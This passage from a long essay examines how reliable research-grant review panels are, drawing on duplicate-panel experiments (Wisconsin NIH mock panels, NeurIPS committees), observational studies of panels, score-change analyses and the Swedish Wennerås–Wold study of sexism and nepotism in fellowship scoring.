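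Every ICML reviewer had read and scored the paper before the discussion began, whereas most members of an NIH grant panel have neither read nor scored the proposal. That puts them closer to Sherif's participants, who made their judgements in a dark room, than to reviewers defending their own scores, so the ICML result offers little reassurance about them. A funder could test at little expense whether the first speaker sways these members by randomly choosing which assigned reviewer speaks first and comparing their votes.

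## Four panels scoring the same 25 applications

A funder could find out how far a decision depends on who sits on the panel by giving the same proposals to several panels and comparing the results. Hesselberg and colleagues call this the most direct test of a panel's reliability, but say it is usually too expensive to run. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran the test with its own panels. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017) describes four meetings at which 42 scientists reviewed real proposals that cancer researchers had sent to NIH.

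All the reviewers had recently won NIH cancer grants. Three panels, with 10, 12 and 12 members, met at a hotel near Chicago's O'Hare airport, and a fourth, with 8, met by video. A retired NIH official who had run many real panels chose the 25 proposals, matched them to reviewers and attended every meeting. NIH had funded 16 of the proposals at the first attempt. The other nine were the original versions of proposals that NIH had turned down and then funded after revision. The team replaced the names of all research staff with invented ones and filmed the meetings.

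The panels followed NIH's procedure at the time. Each proposal had three assigned reviewers, and the panels discussed the better-rated half. Fourteen of the proposals went to all four panels and the rest to two or three. No funding depended on the outcome, but 78 per cent of the reviewers who answered a survey called the meeting very similar or identical to a real one.

### Agreement within panels but not between them

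Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of reviewers. It is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as they would by chance, and it can fall below 0. By convention, a value of at least 0.8 counts as reliable.

| | Within panels (mean alpha) | Between panels (alpha) |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
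| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Members of the same panel came to agree much more with each other, but different panels ended up agreeing no better than chance. Someone who watched only one meeting would have seen experts resolve their differences, and could not have known that other panels were reaching different scores.

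All four panels received the proposal that Pier and colleagues call "Abel". On NIH's final scale, where 10 is best and 90 is worst, the first panel gave it 20, the second 29.1 and the third 50. The fourth set it aside without discussion. Abel scored best among the 11 proposals the first panel discussed and worst among the 11 the third panel discussed, so the gap does not simply reflect a harsh third panel. The gap would probably have determined whether Abel was funded. *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) describes another Wisconsin sample, in which the proposals NIH funded at the first attempt had scored between 14 and 27.

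Only two proposals, "Foster" and "Henry", were discussed by all four panels. For these two and "Abel", the table gives the average preliminary score (multiplied by ten), then the final panel score.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abel | 20 → 20 | 27 → 29.1 | 33 → 50 | 37 → not discussed |
| Foster | 27 → 42 | 30 → 38.2 | 27 → 29.2 | 33 → 45 |
| Henry | 27 → 52 | 27 → 35.5 | 33 → 35 | 23 → 32.5 |

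The alphas are weaker evidence than they appear that discussion increased disagreement between the panels. The preliminary figures cover all 25 proposals, but the final figures cover only the better ones, because a panel gave final scores only to the proposals it discussed. Pier and colleagues report a preliminary alpha between panels of 0.231 for all 25 proposals and −0.012 for the discussed proposals alone. On the discussed proposals, then, the panels agreed no better than chance either before or after they met.

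The spread of scores is better evidence. Among the 12 proposals that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring panels grew from 0.71 points to 1.31 on the nine-point scale (p = 0.051). But triage contributes to this growth because it lets through only proposals with good preliminary averages. Those averages start close together, so almost any later change will widen the gap.

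In the published scores, the assigned reviewers' average got worse in 26 of the 41 discussions and better in only 4. If reviewers had only moved toward each other's scores, each panel's average would have stayed where it was, as it did in the conference discussions at ICML. Some of this shift is expected, since a proposal may survive triage because it happened to draw three generous reviewers, and discussion may then correct their scores. The shift also fits the medical-school experiments, in which reviewers seemed more willing to lower a score than to raise one.

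### What a 4 means

The films suggest one way that panels come to score the same application differently. Pier and colleagues call it "score calibration talk" when a reviewer justifies a score or someone else challenges it. They counted 71 such moments, 15 of them challenges, which took up about half an hour in total.

One challenge came when the first panel discussed a proposal called "Molloy". All three assigned reviewers announced a final score of 4. The chair started to ask whether anyone would vote outside the range, then stopped to say that the concerns they had heard were "pretty serious" and that 4 was a very high score. Another member agreed. One reviewer moved to 5, and the other two followed.

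The assigned reviewers' scores set the range for everyone else, so the range was now 5 to 5, and Molloy's final score was 50. If the chair had said nothing, it would probably have been about 40. The chair had added only an opinion about which number suited the faults the reviewers had already described, and no new facts about the science. Another panel, whose reviewers had started from the same preliminary average of 3.0, gave Molloy 30.

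In the second panel, a member told one of Foster's reviewers that his summary sounded more like a 5 than the 4 he had given. He listed some strengths and said he would give the proposal a 2 if the applicants fixed one weakness and resubmitted it. She had taken the score as a grade, and asked whether he meant the 4 to encourage the applicants. He agreed that he did, so the score was partly a message to them.

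Panels in which members challenged each other more often also changed more scores. The correlation was 0.98, but it rests on eight data points from four panels, and members may challenge a score mostly when the reviewer who gave it already doubts it. The more the reviewers within panels converged on a proposal, the further apart the panels tended to end up, with a correlation of −0.61 across 20 data points. Neither correlation shows that discussion caused the panels to diverge.

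In a second paper on the same 25 proposals, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues examined individual reviewers' scores and written critiques. The paper reports 43 reviewers rather than 42. They found no agreement in the scores, in the critiques, or in how reviewers turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), an article from the university, reports that each reviewer was consistent but that reviewers differed in how heavily they counted a weakness.

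Calibration is useful because reviewers who never discussed scores would keep these private scales, but each panel calibrates only to itself. Pier and colleagues suggest, but did not test, giving every panel in a specialty the same few standard proposals to score as a benchmark, or moving reviewers between panels so that conventions spread.

### Were the proposals too alike?

NIH eventually funded all 25 proposals in the Wisconsin sample, so it contained no bad ones. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) argue in *When zero may not be zero* that reviewers of such a sample will almost inevitably seem to disagree. Removing the weak proposals leaves a set that varies less in quality, but reviewers' scores for each proposal still vary about as much, so reliability falls even though the reviewing is no worse.

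Erosheva and colleagues showed this with preliminary scores for 2,076 proposals drawn at random from a set that covered the full range of quality at NIH. The reliability was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best two thirds of the proposals, the estimated reliability fell to exactly zero. They add that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, the usual statistical method can give an estimate of zero when the true value is small but positive.

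Their objection was to the 2018 paper, which had estimated a reliability of 0 for a single reviewer, with a margin of error reaching 0.14. Other researchers had since cited it as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. The objection is correct that the paper doesn't show this, because a reviewer who cannot rank 25 good proposals may still be able to tell them from bad ones.

It is less clear that the narrow range explains the whole result. Erosheva and colleagues trimmed their data by the same scores whose agreement they were measuring, which reduces the differences between proposals more than selection by other reviewers would. In the Wisconsin sample, earlier NIH panels had done the selecting. Suppose that merit and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves, that a single reviewer's reliability is 0.34 over all proposals, and that the sample comes from the top 18 per cent, roughly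 where Erosheva and colleagues place it. If the earlier panels had identified that top 18 per cent perfectly, reliability among the selected proposals would be about 0.10, within the 2018 paper's margin of error. If the panels had chosen with a reliability of 0.61, they would have let in some middling proposals, and reliability among those selected would be about 0.21, outside the margin. The nine proposals that NIH had at first rejected should raise the expected figure further. The narrow range can therefore explain the whole result only if NIH's own panels had chosen very well.

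Forscher and colleagues used a more varied sample and far more reviewers. NIH had funded half of their 48 proposals at the first attempt and the other half only after revision, and 412 scientists reviewed them, about 26 for each proposal. With that many reviewers, an estimate of zero is much less likely to be due to chance. They estimated the reliability of three reviewers at 0.2 and found that reaching 0.5 would take 12. This implies about 0.08 for a single reviewer, close to the Wisconsin panels' figure before discussion. The range of proposals is still restricted, though less severely, because NIH eventually funded all of these too.

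The most reliable criterion in that study was the quality of the applicant, with a reliability of about 0.3 for three reviewers. The least reliable was the significance of the research, which would have needed 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers judge applicants by counting their papers and grants. Different reviewers would get similar counts and therefore agree, but the counts may have little to do with the project.

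The similarity of the proposals lowers the reliability figure, but it does not explain why two panels' scores for the Abel proposal differed by 30 points.

The objection also doesn't help applicants near a funding line much, because NIH has to choose among strong proposals like theirs. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was good enough to fund 81 to 82 per cent of the time for the poorer proposals, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the time for the best. Erosheva and colleagues reply that NIH asks reviewers to place each proposal among all those it might receive, which encourages them to weed out the weak ones. The same reviewers might make finer distinctions if they compared only the strong proposals in a separate second stage. That seems worth trying, but nobody has yet shown that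 it works.

### Other duplicate reviews

In the best-known early test, reported in *Science* in 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon mailed 150 US National Science Foundation proposals to new reviewers. The sample had 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals from each of three fields, chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The Coles concluded that a second, equally qualified group would reverse perhaps 25 to 30 per cent of the decisions. With half of the proposals funded, tossing a coin would reverse 50 per cent, so the real process was about halfway between chance and perfect consistency.

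These reviewers never met, so the study shows how much depends on the choice of reviewers but not what discussion adds. Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues tested the effect of discussion in Finland in 2012, with a design much like Wisconsin's. According to Pier and colleagues, Fogelholm's team randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels, which reviewed the same 65 proposals to the Academy of Finland's health research council. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable.

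The largest experiments of this kind come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, where committees judge finished papers. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the papers to two separate committees. Their paper *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers. Each committee accepted 43 or 44 papers, but only 22 papers were accepted by both. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23 per cent. If the committees had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on 35 per cent.

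The 23 per cent disagreement rate understates how much the committees differed over which papers to accept, because both rejected most of what they saw and these shared rejections make up most of the agreement. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected about half. One committee chose 29 papers for talks and other special attention, the other chose 25, and only 3 papers were on both lists. The papers in the comparison covered the whole range of submissions, so restricted range cannot explain the disagreement. The pattern is still the one Erosheva and colleagues would predict, with reviewers able to agree on what to reject but not on which papers were best.

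In 24 cases in 2021, every member of one committee wanted to accept a paper that every member of the other wanted to reject, so a committee's unanimity was not a good reason to trust its decision in those cases.

When two committees disagreed about a paper, Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs what they thought of the other committee's reviews. In 48 per cent of the answers, the chair said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45 per cent the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7 per cent the chair thought the other committee was right. Some of the disagreements arose because one committee had found a wrong proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. A funder should want to know whether a disagreement came from a difference in information, as in these cases, or from a difference in taste.

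NeurIPS also provides a check on the Wisconsin result. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers discussed the papers, and at 0.586 afterwards. As in Finland, discussion did not bring the committees' scores closer together, but it did not push them further apart either. NeurIPS covered 882 papers and Wisconsin only 12 applications, so NeurIPS is the better guide to the usual effect of discussion, although its reviewers discuss in writing and no chair reads out a range of scores. On the evidence so far, a funder should not count on discussion to make its decisions more repeatable, and has only weak reason to fear that it will make them less so.

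Reviewers at some funders agree fairly well. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, analysed 24,897 proposals for European fellowships and training networks. Three reviewers scored each proposal out of 100 and then met to agree on a score. A reviewer's first score was typically about 5 points from the mean of the three, and the intraclass correlation was 0.67. If that figure describes the average of three reviewers, it is close to the 0.61 that Erosheva and colleagues found at NIH. For 61 per cent of proposals, the agreed score was within 2 points of the initial average, so the meeting in Brussels usually changed the score very little.

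### Where disagreement comes from at four Norwegian funders

A funder that cannot afford duplicate panels can still measure how much its reviewers agree before they discuss the proposals. Hesselberg and colleagues did this for four Norwegian funders in a September 2026 study. They collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 proposals from 2013 to 2024, with an average of between three and five reviews per proposal. The reliability of the average score was 0.50 at the Research Council of Norway and the Foundation Dam, 0.61 at the Kavli Trust and 0.65 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. To reach 0.75, the funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per proposal.

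Hesselberg and colleagues had registered 15 predictions about what makes reviewers disagree. Four were confirmed, four had significant results in the opposite direction, and the other seven had no clear result. The confirmed effects were tiny. Reviewers of the same sex agreed about 2 per cent more than an evenly mixed group, and reviewers of similar age about 1 per cent more. The amount of money requested made no difference. Disagreement was higher in the humanities than in mathematics and the natural sciences, by about 13 per cent of the average gap, but nearly all the data on this came from one funder. Differences between funders seemed to account for 17 per cent of the variation, but this fell to 0.5 per cent when the researchers left out the Kavli Trust, which had only 12 reviewers.

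Most disagreement comes from how individual reviewers judge individual proposals. Stable differences between reviewers explain so little of it that adjusting every score for its reviewer's usual severity would shrink the average gap by only about 1.5 per cent. Similarly, the Wisconsin panels' average scores before they met were all between 3.29 and 3.60, so no panel was much harsher than another, yet a proposal called "Bretz" averaged 3.0 in one panel and 6.3 in another.

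That makes it hard to remove through training. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent review from Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, which found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method worked. They instead favour measures such as worked examples of what each score means. The argument over Molloy's 4 seems to be another reason to provide them.

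The Norwegian data consist of independent scores, so they cannot show what panels do with those scores. Hesselberg and colleagues think independent scores are still the best basis for estimating reliability. A single agreed score hides how much the reviewers disagreed, and reviewers who agree more after a meeting may only have deferred to each other.

### When disagreement is useful

Jonathan Cole did not think his results showed an unfair process. He expected experts to disagree on rational grounds, such as how promising a method is, when proposals are at the edge of current knowledge. Lee, the philosopher who introduced the term "commensuration bias", has similarly argued that low agreement can reflect legitimate differences of perspective. A blog post entitled *peer review agreement* takes up her argument and concludes that funders and journals should stop turning opinions into numbers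 so early. Averaging a 2 and a 6 to get a 4 leaves out the reasons for both scores.

The post's remedy is for reviewers to discuss their differences and agree on a joint view. The Wisconsin panels had that opportunity, and three of them gave Abel scores of 20, 29.1 and 50. Reviewers can settle a disagreement through discussion and still be wrong. Discussion is most likely to help when one reviewer knows something the others don't, such as the error in a proof that only one NeurIPS committee found. It helps less when reviewers see the same faults and differ only in how they score them. A funder learns nothing about the proposal from that kind of disagreement, so nothing is lost by removing it.

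Cortes and Lawrence defend disagreement on other grounds. Two committees that accepted papers by counting each paper's references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. Since reviewers will make mistakes anyway, Cortes and Lawrence would prefer the mistakes to vary, so that the same kind of paper is not rejected every time. After adjusting for harsh and lenient reviewers, they estimated that about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that a reviewer did not share with the others.

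Their follow-up suggests that these opinions were often about things nobody could yet know. Seven years later, the accepted papers' scores had no significant correlation with their citation counts (0.05). Among the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but real (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure, but if reviewers cannot predict them among good papers, even a committee that agreed on which good papers to accept would mostly be guessing.

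The benefit of varied mistakes depends on applicants having more than one chance. Suppose that a good but unusual proposal has a 30 per cent chance of success with any one panel. If panels err independently, an applicant who tries three times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. If all panels share the same taste, they all accept the same 30 per cent of such proposals, and trying again does not help. Noise therefore protects unusual research from a shared prejudice. However, weak proposals get the same extra chances, every attempt takes up applicants' and reviewers' time, and a researcher whose contract ends this year may not be able to try again.

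## Observations of real panels at work

The scientists on the Wisconsin mock panels knew that no grant depended on their scores. Sociologists have also studied panels that awarded real grants, by interviewing the members and sometimes sitting in on their meetings. The best-known of these studies, by the Harvard sociologist Michèle Lamont, is one of the strongest defences of panels against the charge that they are not neutral.

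### Lamont's customary rules

For *How Professors Think* (2009), Lamont studied twelve panels in five American competitions for fellowships and grants in the humanities and social sciences. She carried out 81 interviews with panellists, chairs and the funders' staff, and watched three of the panels. The panels mixed disciplines, so a historian might have to judge a political scientist's proposal.

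Lamont found that panellists follow a set of customary rules. They defer to whoever knows the applicant's field best, and they stay collegial by hearing each other out and accepting compromises. They are expected to set aside their own interests. They also try to be consistent, which is hard because they want to hold every proposal to the same standard but also judge each one by the standards of its own discipline.

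In *A Fairness Doctrine For Academia*, a book excerpt published by HuffPost, Lamont rejects the idea that quality is already in a proposal for a good judge to find. Anyone competent to judge research learned what good research is from particular teachers, colleagues and books, so no competent judge is free of their influence. To complain that a panel is not neutral in this sense is to compare it with a panel that could not exist. A panel can, however, bring together people with different training and have them argue under rules that stop any one of them from imposing their own taste. On this view, panellists produce fairness by following those rules.

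Lamont writes that "biases are unavoidable" and that nobody can know for sure whether the best proposals win. But she thinks panellists' faith in merit helps make the system fairly meritocratic, because panellists who believe in merit prepare for hours and argue carefully, which cynics would not bother to do. That is plausible, although Castilla and Benard's experiments suggest that talk of merit can also make evaluators favour men.

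Lamont's account implies that panels will often fail the second test of neutrality, that another qualified panel would make the same decision. If members decide what counts as excellent by talking to each other, different members will reach a different result. Two panels could follow every customary rule and still fund different people, because the rules mostly govern how members treat one another, and even the rule of consistency applies only within a panel. The mock panels of Pier et al. had the same problem, since discussion increased agreement within panels but not between them.

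Lamont could reply that the test is too strict, since there may be several reasonable ways to rank a historian against an anthropologist. This is a good answer when panels disagree about what research is for, but a poor one when they agree on a proposal's faults and differ only over whether those faults deserve a 4 or a 5.

Deference can make the result depend even more on who is on the panel. If a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.26, three independent reviewers together reach 0.51, but a panel that always follows one expert stays at 0.26, unless the expert is a much better judge than the others. Yet a panel should sometimes defer to a specialist, though whether it has the right one is largely luck. Athene Donald, a physicist who has sat on many panels, points out in *The ABC of panel scoring* (2017) that sometimes only a specialist will see that a convincing proposal makes a fundamentally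 flawed assumption.

Collegiality also has risks. Lamont warns that members who respect each other's authority may start trading votes. Donald recalls only one panel on which a group seemed to act as a cartel, and says that an oversight panel spotted and corrected the problem. A less visible problem is that programme officers tend to invite collegial scholars with established careers, who may also be the most conventional. If every panel consists of such people, all the panels may reject the same daring proposals.

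Most of Lamont's evidence comes from people who had just served on panels and had reason to think well of them. She suggests that faith in peer review may rise and fall with a person's own success, and that researchers should find out whether outsiders trust it least.

### Opening scores in Stockholm

In late summer 2013, the Swedish sociologist Lambros Roumbanis and two colleagues watched ten of the Swedish Research Council's nineteen panels in the natural and engineering sciences, each for two days, at a conference hotel in Stockholm. He reported the results in Swedish in *Akademiska omdömen under osäkerhet* (2015) and in English in *Academic judgments under uncertainty* (2017).

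Three reviewers had usually scored each proposal at home before the meeting. They rated originality, scientific quality and the applicant's competence from 1 to 7, with 7 the best, and feasibility from 1 to 3. Software combined their scores into an average ranking of all the proposals, which the panel used as its starting point. During the meeting, a large screen showed the applicants' names and everyone's scores, and the panel had to agree on a final set of scores for each proposal.

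Roumbanis argues that these opening numbers acted as anchors, keeping later scores close to them. He cites an experiment in which experienced judges gave sentences for identical crimes that differed by up to eight months, depending on the sentence the prosecutor had demanded.

In one panel, a reviewer gave a proposal 6 for originality, 6 for quality, 6 for competence and 3 for feasibility. Another gave it 2, 3, 2 and 3. Both argued their case, and neither would give way. After a long dispute, the chair settled the matter by entering his own scores of 4, 4, 4 and 3. Roumbanis asks what would have happened if the chair had started with 5s. He adds in a footnote that the harsher reviewer had said on another occasion that she was in a bad mood when she read some of the proposals. If this was one of them, her mood may have affected the outcome.

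The episode is weaker evidence of anchoring than it looks, because averaging the three people's scores and rounding to whole numbers also gives the panel's final scores of 4, 4, 4 and 3. If the chair had given 5s on the first three criteria, averaging would have produced 4, 5 and 4, while following the chair would have produced 5, 5 and 5. One meeting is not enough to tell which the panel would have done.

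Other episodes show more clearly that panels found it hard to move away from their starting point. One reviewer worried aloud that the panel was "sticking with our initial ranking". On the second day of another meeting, a council staff member warned reviewers not to change too much, because that would undo the previous day's work. Members could ask to discuss a proposal near the bottom of the ranking, but this hardly ever led to a grant and usually just improved the scores the applicant would see.

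Yet panels did sometimes abandon high opening scores. One reviewer had given a proposal 6s and 7s. A colleague not assigned to it offered to read it overnight and came back with a much lower opinion. The first reviewer then agreed to lower the scores so far that the proposal had no chance of funding. Roumbanis describes groups as sometimes staying close to their anchors and sometimes moving away from them, but he does not explain when each will happen, as a theory that allows for both should.

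Staying close to the opening scores may also be reasonable, since they are evidence about a proposal. It is an error only if members give the scores more weight than the judgements behind them deserve. Bornmann and Ganser (2025) tested researchers for anchoring by asking them to rate papers they had cited. An irrelevant number had only a small effect on the ratings, and the papers' citation counts had almost no effect.

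Roumbanis suggests that what others have called chance in peer review may partly be anchoring. This makes little difference to the applicant, because luck largely determines which three reviewers supply the anchor. Anchoring would explain why discussion fails to remove the effect of that luck.

### What an observer can see

Roumbanis says he set out to illustrate anchoring, not to measure or prove it. He recognised it only when he reread the notes, and looking back in this way makes it easier to find what the theory predicts. His presence may also have changed what he saw. Donald thinks panel members are usually less reflective over lunch than the ones Roumbanis met, who were probably more reflective because they knew a sociologist was listening.

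Experiments allow comparisons that observation does not. In Stockholm, for example, nobody could watch the same panel discuss the same proposal with different scores on the screen. Teplitskiy and colleagues showed invented scores to randomly chosen reviewers and found that the scores alone could change a reviewer's mind. But experimenters can test only the factors they have thought to vary, and these reviewers worked alone, without colleagues to placate or other proposals waiting for review.

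The observers in Stockholm noticed problems that the scores alone would not show. One reviewer explained that people who know little about a subject tend to give a score in the middle of the scale, so a 4 can mean "average" or "I don't understand this". Another had spent only twenty minutes on some proposals. On the second morning of one meeting, a reviewer told colleagues that she had not slept, because she thought they had given an applicant a low score for quality when none of them understood the proposal. The chair called it a dilemma, said that they could not change anything at that stage, and moved on.

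Funders could combine the two methods. For example, the Swedish Research Council could hide the average ranking from a random half of its panels until they had discussed each proposal, and send observers to both kinds of meeting.

### When the previous proposal matters

The routine of a real panel sometimes comes close to an experiment. *The Sequence Effect in Panel Decisions*, a study in *Organization Science*, uses the records of a large professional services firm, where five senior managers met to divide a budget for research and development projects by consensus, without scores. The panel's secretary grouped the projects by field and ordered each group sometimes by surname, sometimes by application number and sometimes at random. The order should therefore have had little to do with quality, and if the panel judged each project on merit, one decision should not have affected the next.

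The researchers analysed 588 decisions made between 2006 and 2008. When the panel had just funded a project, the next one to receive money got a 23 per cent smaller share of its request than it otherwise would have. Towards the end of a meeting, the reduction was 55 per cent.

These figures come from a statistical model that adjusts for the size of the request, the remaining budget and many other factors. The unadjusted difference is smaller. The published correlation of −0.07 implies that projects received on average about 53 per cent of what they asked for after a funded project and 59 per cent after an unfunded one, counting rejections as zero. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly one time in ten. Adjusting makes sense because slightly better projects tended to follow funded ones, which would hide part of the effect. The researchers also shuffled the order of the projects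 10,000 times, and the real order showed a stronger effect on the chance of funding than at least 95 per cent of the shuffled ones. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers favour an explanation related to the gambler's fallacy. People who have just seen a coin land heads tend to expect tails, and a panel that has just funded a good project may expect the next one to be worse. Consistent with this, two funded projects in a row lowered the next award more than one did. Projects that followed strong ones did slightly better, whereas they should have done worse if strong projects had made them look poor by contrast. A tight budget does not explain the pattern either, because the effect remained after the researchers allowed for the money left. A project funded three places earlier also made no difference, although its cost had reduced the budget just as much.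 The researchers attribute the stronger effect late in meetings to tiredness, which they did not measure.

Research funders differ from this firm in ways that may protect them from this effect. At NIH, reviewers score each proposal before the meeting, and the panel does not decide how much of the requested money to award. If the effect does occur at funders, it is a particularly hard kind of noise to defend, because the same panel would decide differently if it considered the proposals in another order. A funder that discusses proposals in random or alphabetical order could check its own records for the effect. The researchers suggest that panel members first assess projects alone, each in a different random order.

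### How much discussion changes the result

*An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) compared scores before and after discussion for 1,395 proposals that 61 NIH panels had reviewed for the January 2009 round. At the time, NIH scored proposals from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). The average of the three assigned reviewers' preliminary scores correlated at 0.78 with the whole panel's final score, so it accounted for about 61 per cent of the variation in final scores. Scores improved after discussion for 45 per cent of the proposals and worsened for 51 per cent.

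Some scores changed substantially, with one proposal going from 2.60 to 1.43 and another from 1.70 to 2.90. For about one proposal in five, the final score was better or worse than all three preliminary scores, which cannot result from averaging them or anchoring on one. Some of these final scores must have been only slightly outside the preliminary range, however, because that range is very narrow when three reviewers nearly agree.

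The table shows what happened to proposals in four bands of preliminary scores. Martin and colleagues estimate that a score of 1.45 corresponded to the best 12 per cent of proposals, 1.60 to the best 19 per cent and 1.75 to the best 25 per cent.

| Preliminary score | Moved to a better band | Stayed | Moved to a worse band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00–1.45 | – | 85% | 16% |
| 1.46–1.60 | 34% | 37% | 29% |
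| 1.61–1.75 | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| 1.76–3.00 | 13% | 87% | – |

(The first row adds up to 101 because of rounding.)

Discussion rarely lifted a weak proposal into the fundable range or dropped a very strong one out of it, but in the two middle bands, where many reviewers thought the funding line lay, nearly two thirds of proposals changed bands. These bands are only 0.15 points wide, so a small change in score could move a proposal out of its band. Martin and colleagues conclude that discussion had an important practical effect on just over 13 per cent of proposals, those whose scores moved by at least 0.15 points and ended at 1.75 or better. Not all of these proposals would have crossed a funding line, and the figures do not show whether the changes were improvements.

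A 2015 study by Carpenter and colleagues found that discussion changed scores slightly less in teleconferences than in face-to-face meetings. It used reviews run by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which organises panels for other funders. According to *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, the study compared face-to-face meetings from 2009 and 2010 with teleconferences from 2011 and 2012 in the same funding programme. The panels had 7 to 12 experts and at least one "consumer" reviewer. *What makes an effective grants peer reviewer* reports that the researchers suggested people were less engaged by telephone. The proposals and reviewers also changed between the two periods, so the telephone may not be the reason for the difference.

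CIHR, Canada's national funder of health research, commissioned Warren Thorngate, who co-wrote *Judging Merit*, to study its committees. He examined 306 applications from three competitions in 2000 and 2001. A summary from CIHR's institute for health services research, IHSPR (2003), reports that committees on medical research usually agreed on a rating close to the average of their two internal reviewers' initial ratings. Committees on health research, which covers subjects such as how hospitals are run, agreed on ratings significantly below that average.

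The health committees' reviewers had also disagreed more at the start, and the medical-school experiments suggest that disagreement may lower ratings. But the health committees also had lower initial ratings, averaging 3.25 against 3.66 in the other committees, and their ratings depended more on methods and statistics. If a funder compared unadjusted ratings across such committees, health proposals would be at a disadvantage because their ratings start lower and fall further in the meeting.

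Thorngate also found that medical committees tended to base their ratings partly on the applicant's reputation. More than two decades later, *Threats to grant peer review* (Sims Gould, Lasinsky and colleagues, 2025) reported that leaders of Canadian panels said reputation can still decide between similar applications.

### What reviewers believe

Reviewers think discussion matters a great deal. Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020), in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, analysed a 2016 survey of biomedical scientists about the last panel they had sat on. Of the 671 who had recently served as reviewers, 71 per cent called discussion very or extremely effective in influencing the outcome, 88 per cent called it fair and balanced, and 60 per cent thought it promoted the best science. The survey went to 13,091 people and fewer than one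 in ten replied, so people with strong feelings about panels may be overrepresented.

These beliefs seem to conflict with estimates, cited by Gallo and colleagues, that discussion moves only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line. But when few proposals win, that can change a large share of the grants. Suppose a panel discusses 100 proposals and the funder can pay for 20. If discussion changes the outcome for 10, five gain a grant and five lose one, so a quarter of the grants go to different applicants. Reviewers may also remember the few proposals whose fate changed better than the many whose scores hardly moved.

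Discussion also shapes the votes of members who gave no preliminary score, and comparing averages before and after a meeting cannot measure this effect. In the survey, 79 per cent of reviewers thought the discussion was enough for these members to score proposals well, but some doubted this in their comments. One wrote that members simply decide which assigned reviewer they like more and vote the same way. If that is common, discussion can strongly influence thirty votes while barely changing the average.

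## Sex and personal ties at the Swedish Medical Research Council

Surveys show what reviewers believe about panels, but researchers need the panels' scores to learn whether they favour some applicants over others. Funders usually keep these scores confidential. In the 1990s, two medical researchers at Göteborg University obtained the Swedish Medical Research Council's scores by going to court.

In *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, Wennerås and Wold (1997) investigated why women who applied to the Swedish Medical Research Council for postdoctoral fellowships succeeded less than half as often as men. The council refused to show them the reviewers' scores. Swedish law gives everyone access to documents held by public authorities, except those it defines as secret, so they appealed, and an administrative court ruled in their favour in 1995. They reported that reviewers had not left the council's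 committees in large numbers since the ruling, although defenders of secrecy often claim that good reviewers would refuse to serve if anyone could look up their scores.

### Twenty fellowships

In 1995, 62 men and 52 women applied for 20 fellowships. Sixteen of the men (26 per cent) and four of the women (8 per cent) won one. Each application went to one of 11 committees, where five reviewers scored it from 0 to 4 for the applicant's scientific competence, the relevance of the research and the quality of the methods. Only 5 of the 55 reviewers were women.

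On average, women scored 10 per cent lower than men for competence, 7 per cent lower for methods and 5 per cent lower for relevance. The council multiplied each reviewer's three scores together, which widened the gap. Women's final scores averaged 13.8 out of 64, 19 per cent lower than the men's average of 17.0.

To test whether lower output could explain women's lower scores for competence, Wennerås and Wold measured each applicant's output in six ways. They counted papers, citations to those papers in 1994, and "impact points", both for all of an applicant's papers and for only those with the applicant as first author. Each paper earned points equal to its journal's impact factor, the number of citations the journal's average paper receives in a year. The average applicant had 40 points.

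They then ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors adds to a score when the others stay the same. Besides output and sex, the factors included nationality, education, field, university, committee, research experience abroad, letters of recommendation and ties to a committee member. The model that fitted best used total impact points and accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in competence scores. Without its smaller terms, it was

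competence score = 2.09 + 0.0033 × impact points + 0.21 (if a man) + 0.22 (if tied to a member)

To make up the 0.21 points by publishing, a woman needed 64 extra impact points (0.21 / 0.0033), with a margin of error from 35 to 93. That is about three more papers in *Nature* or *Science*, or 20 in a good specialist journal. She would have needed 104 points, 2.6 times the average, to get the same competence score as a man with 40.

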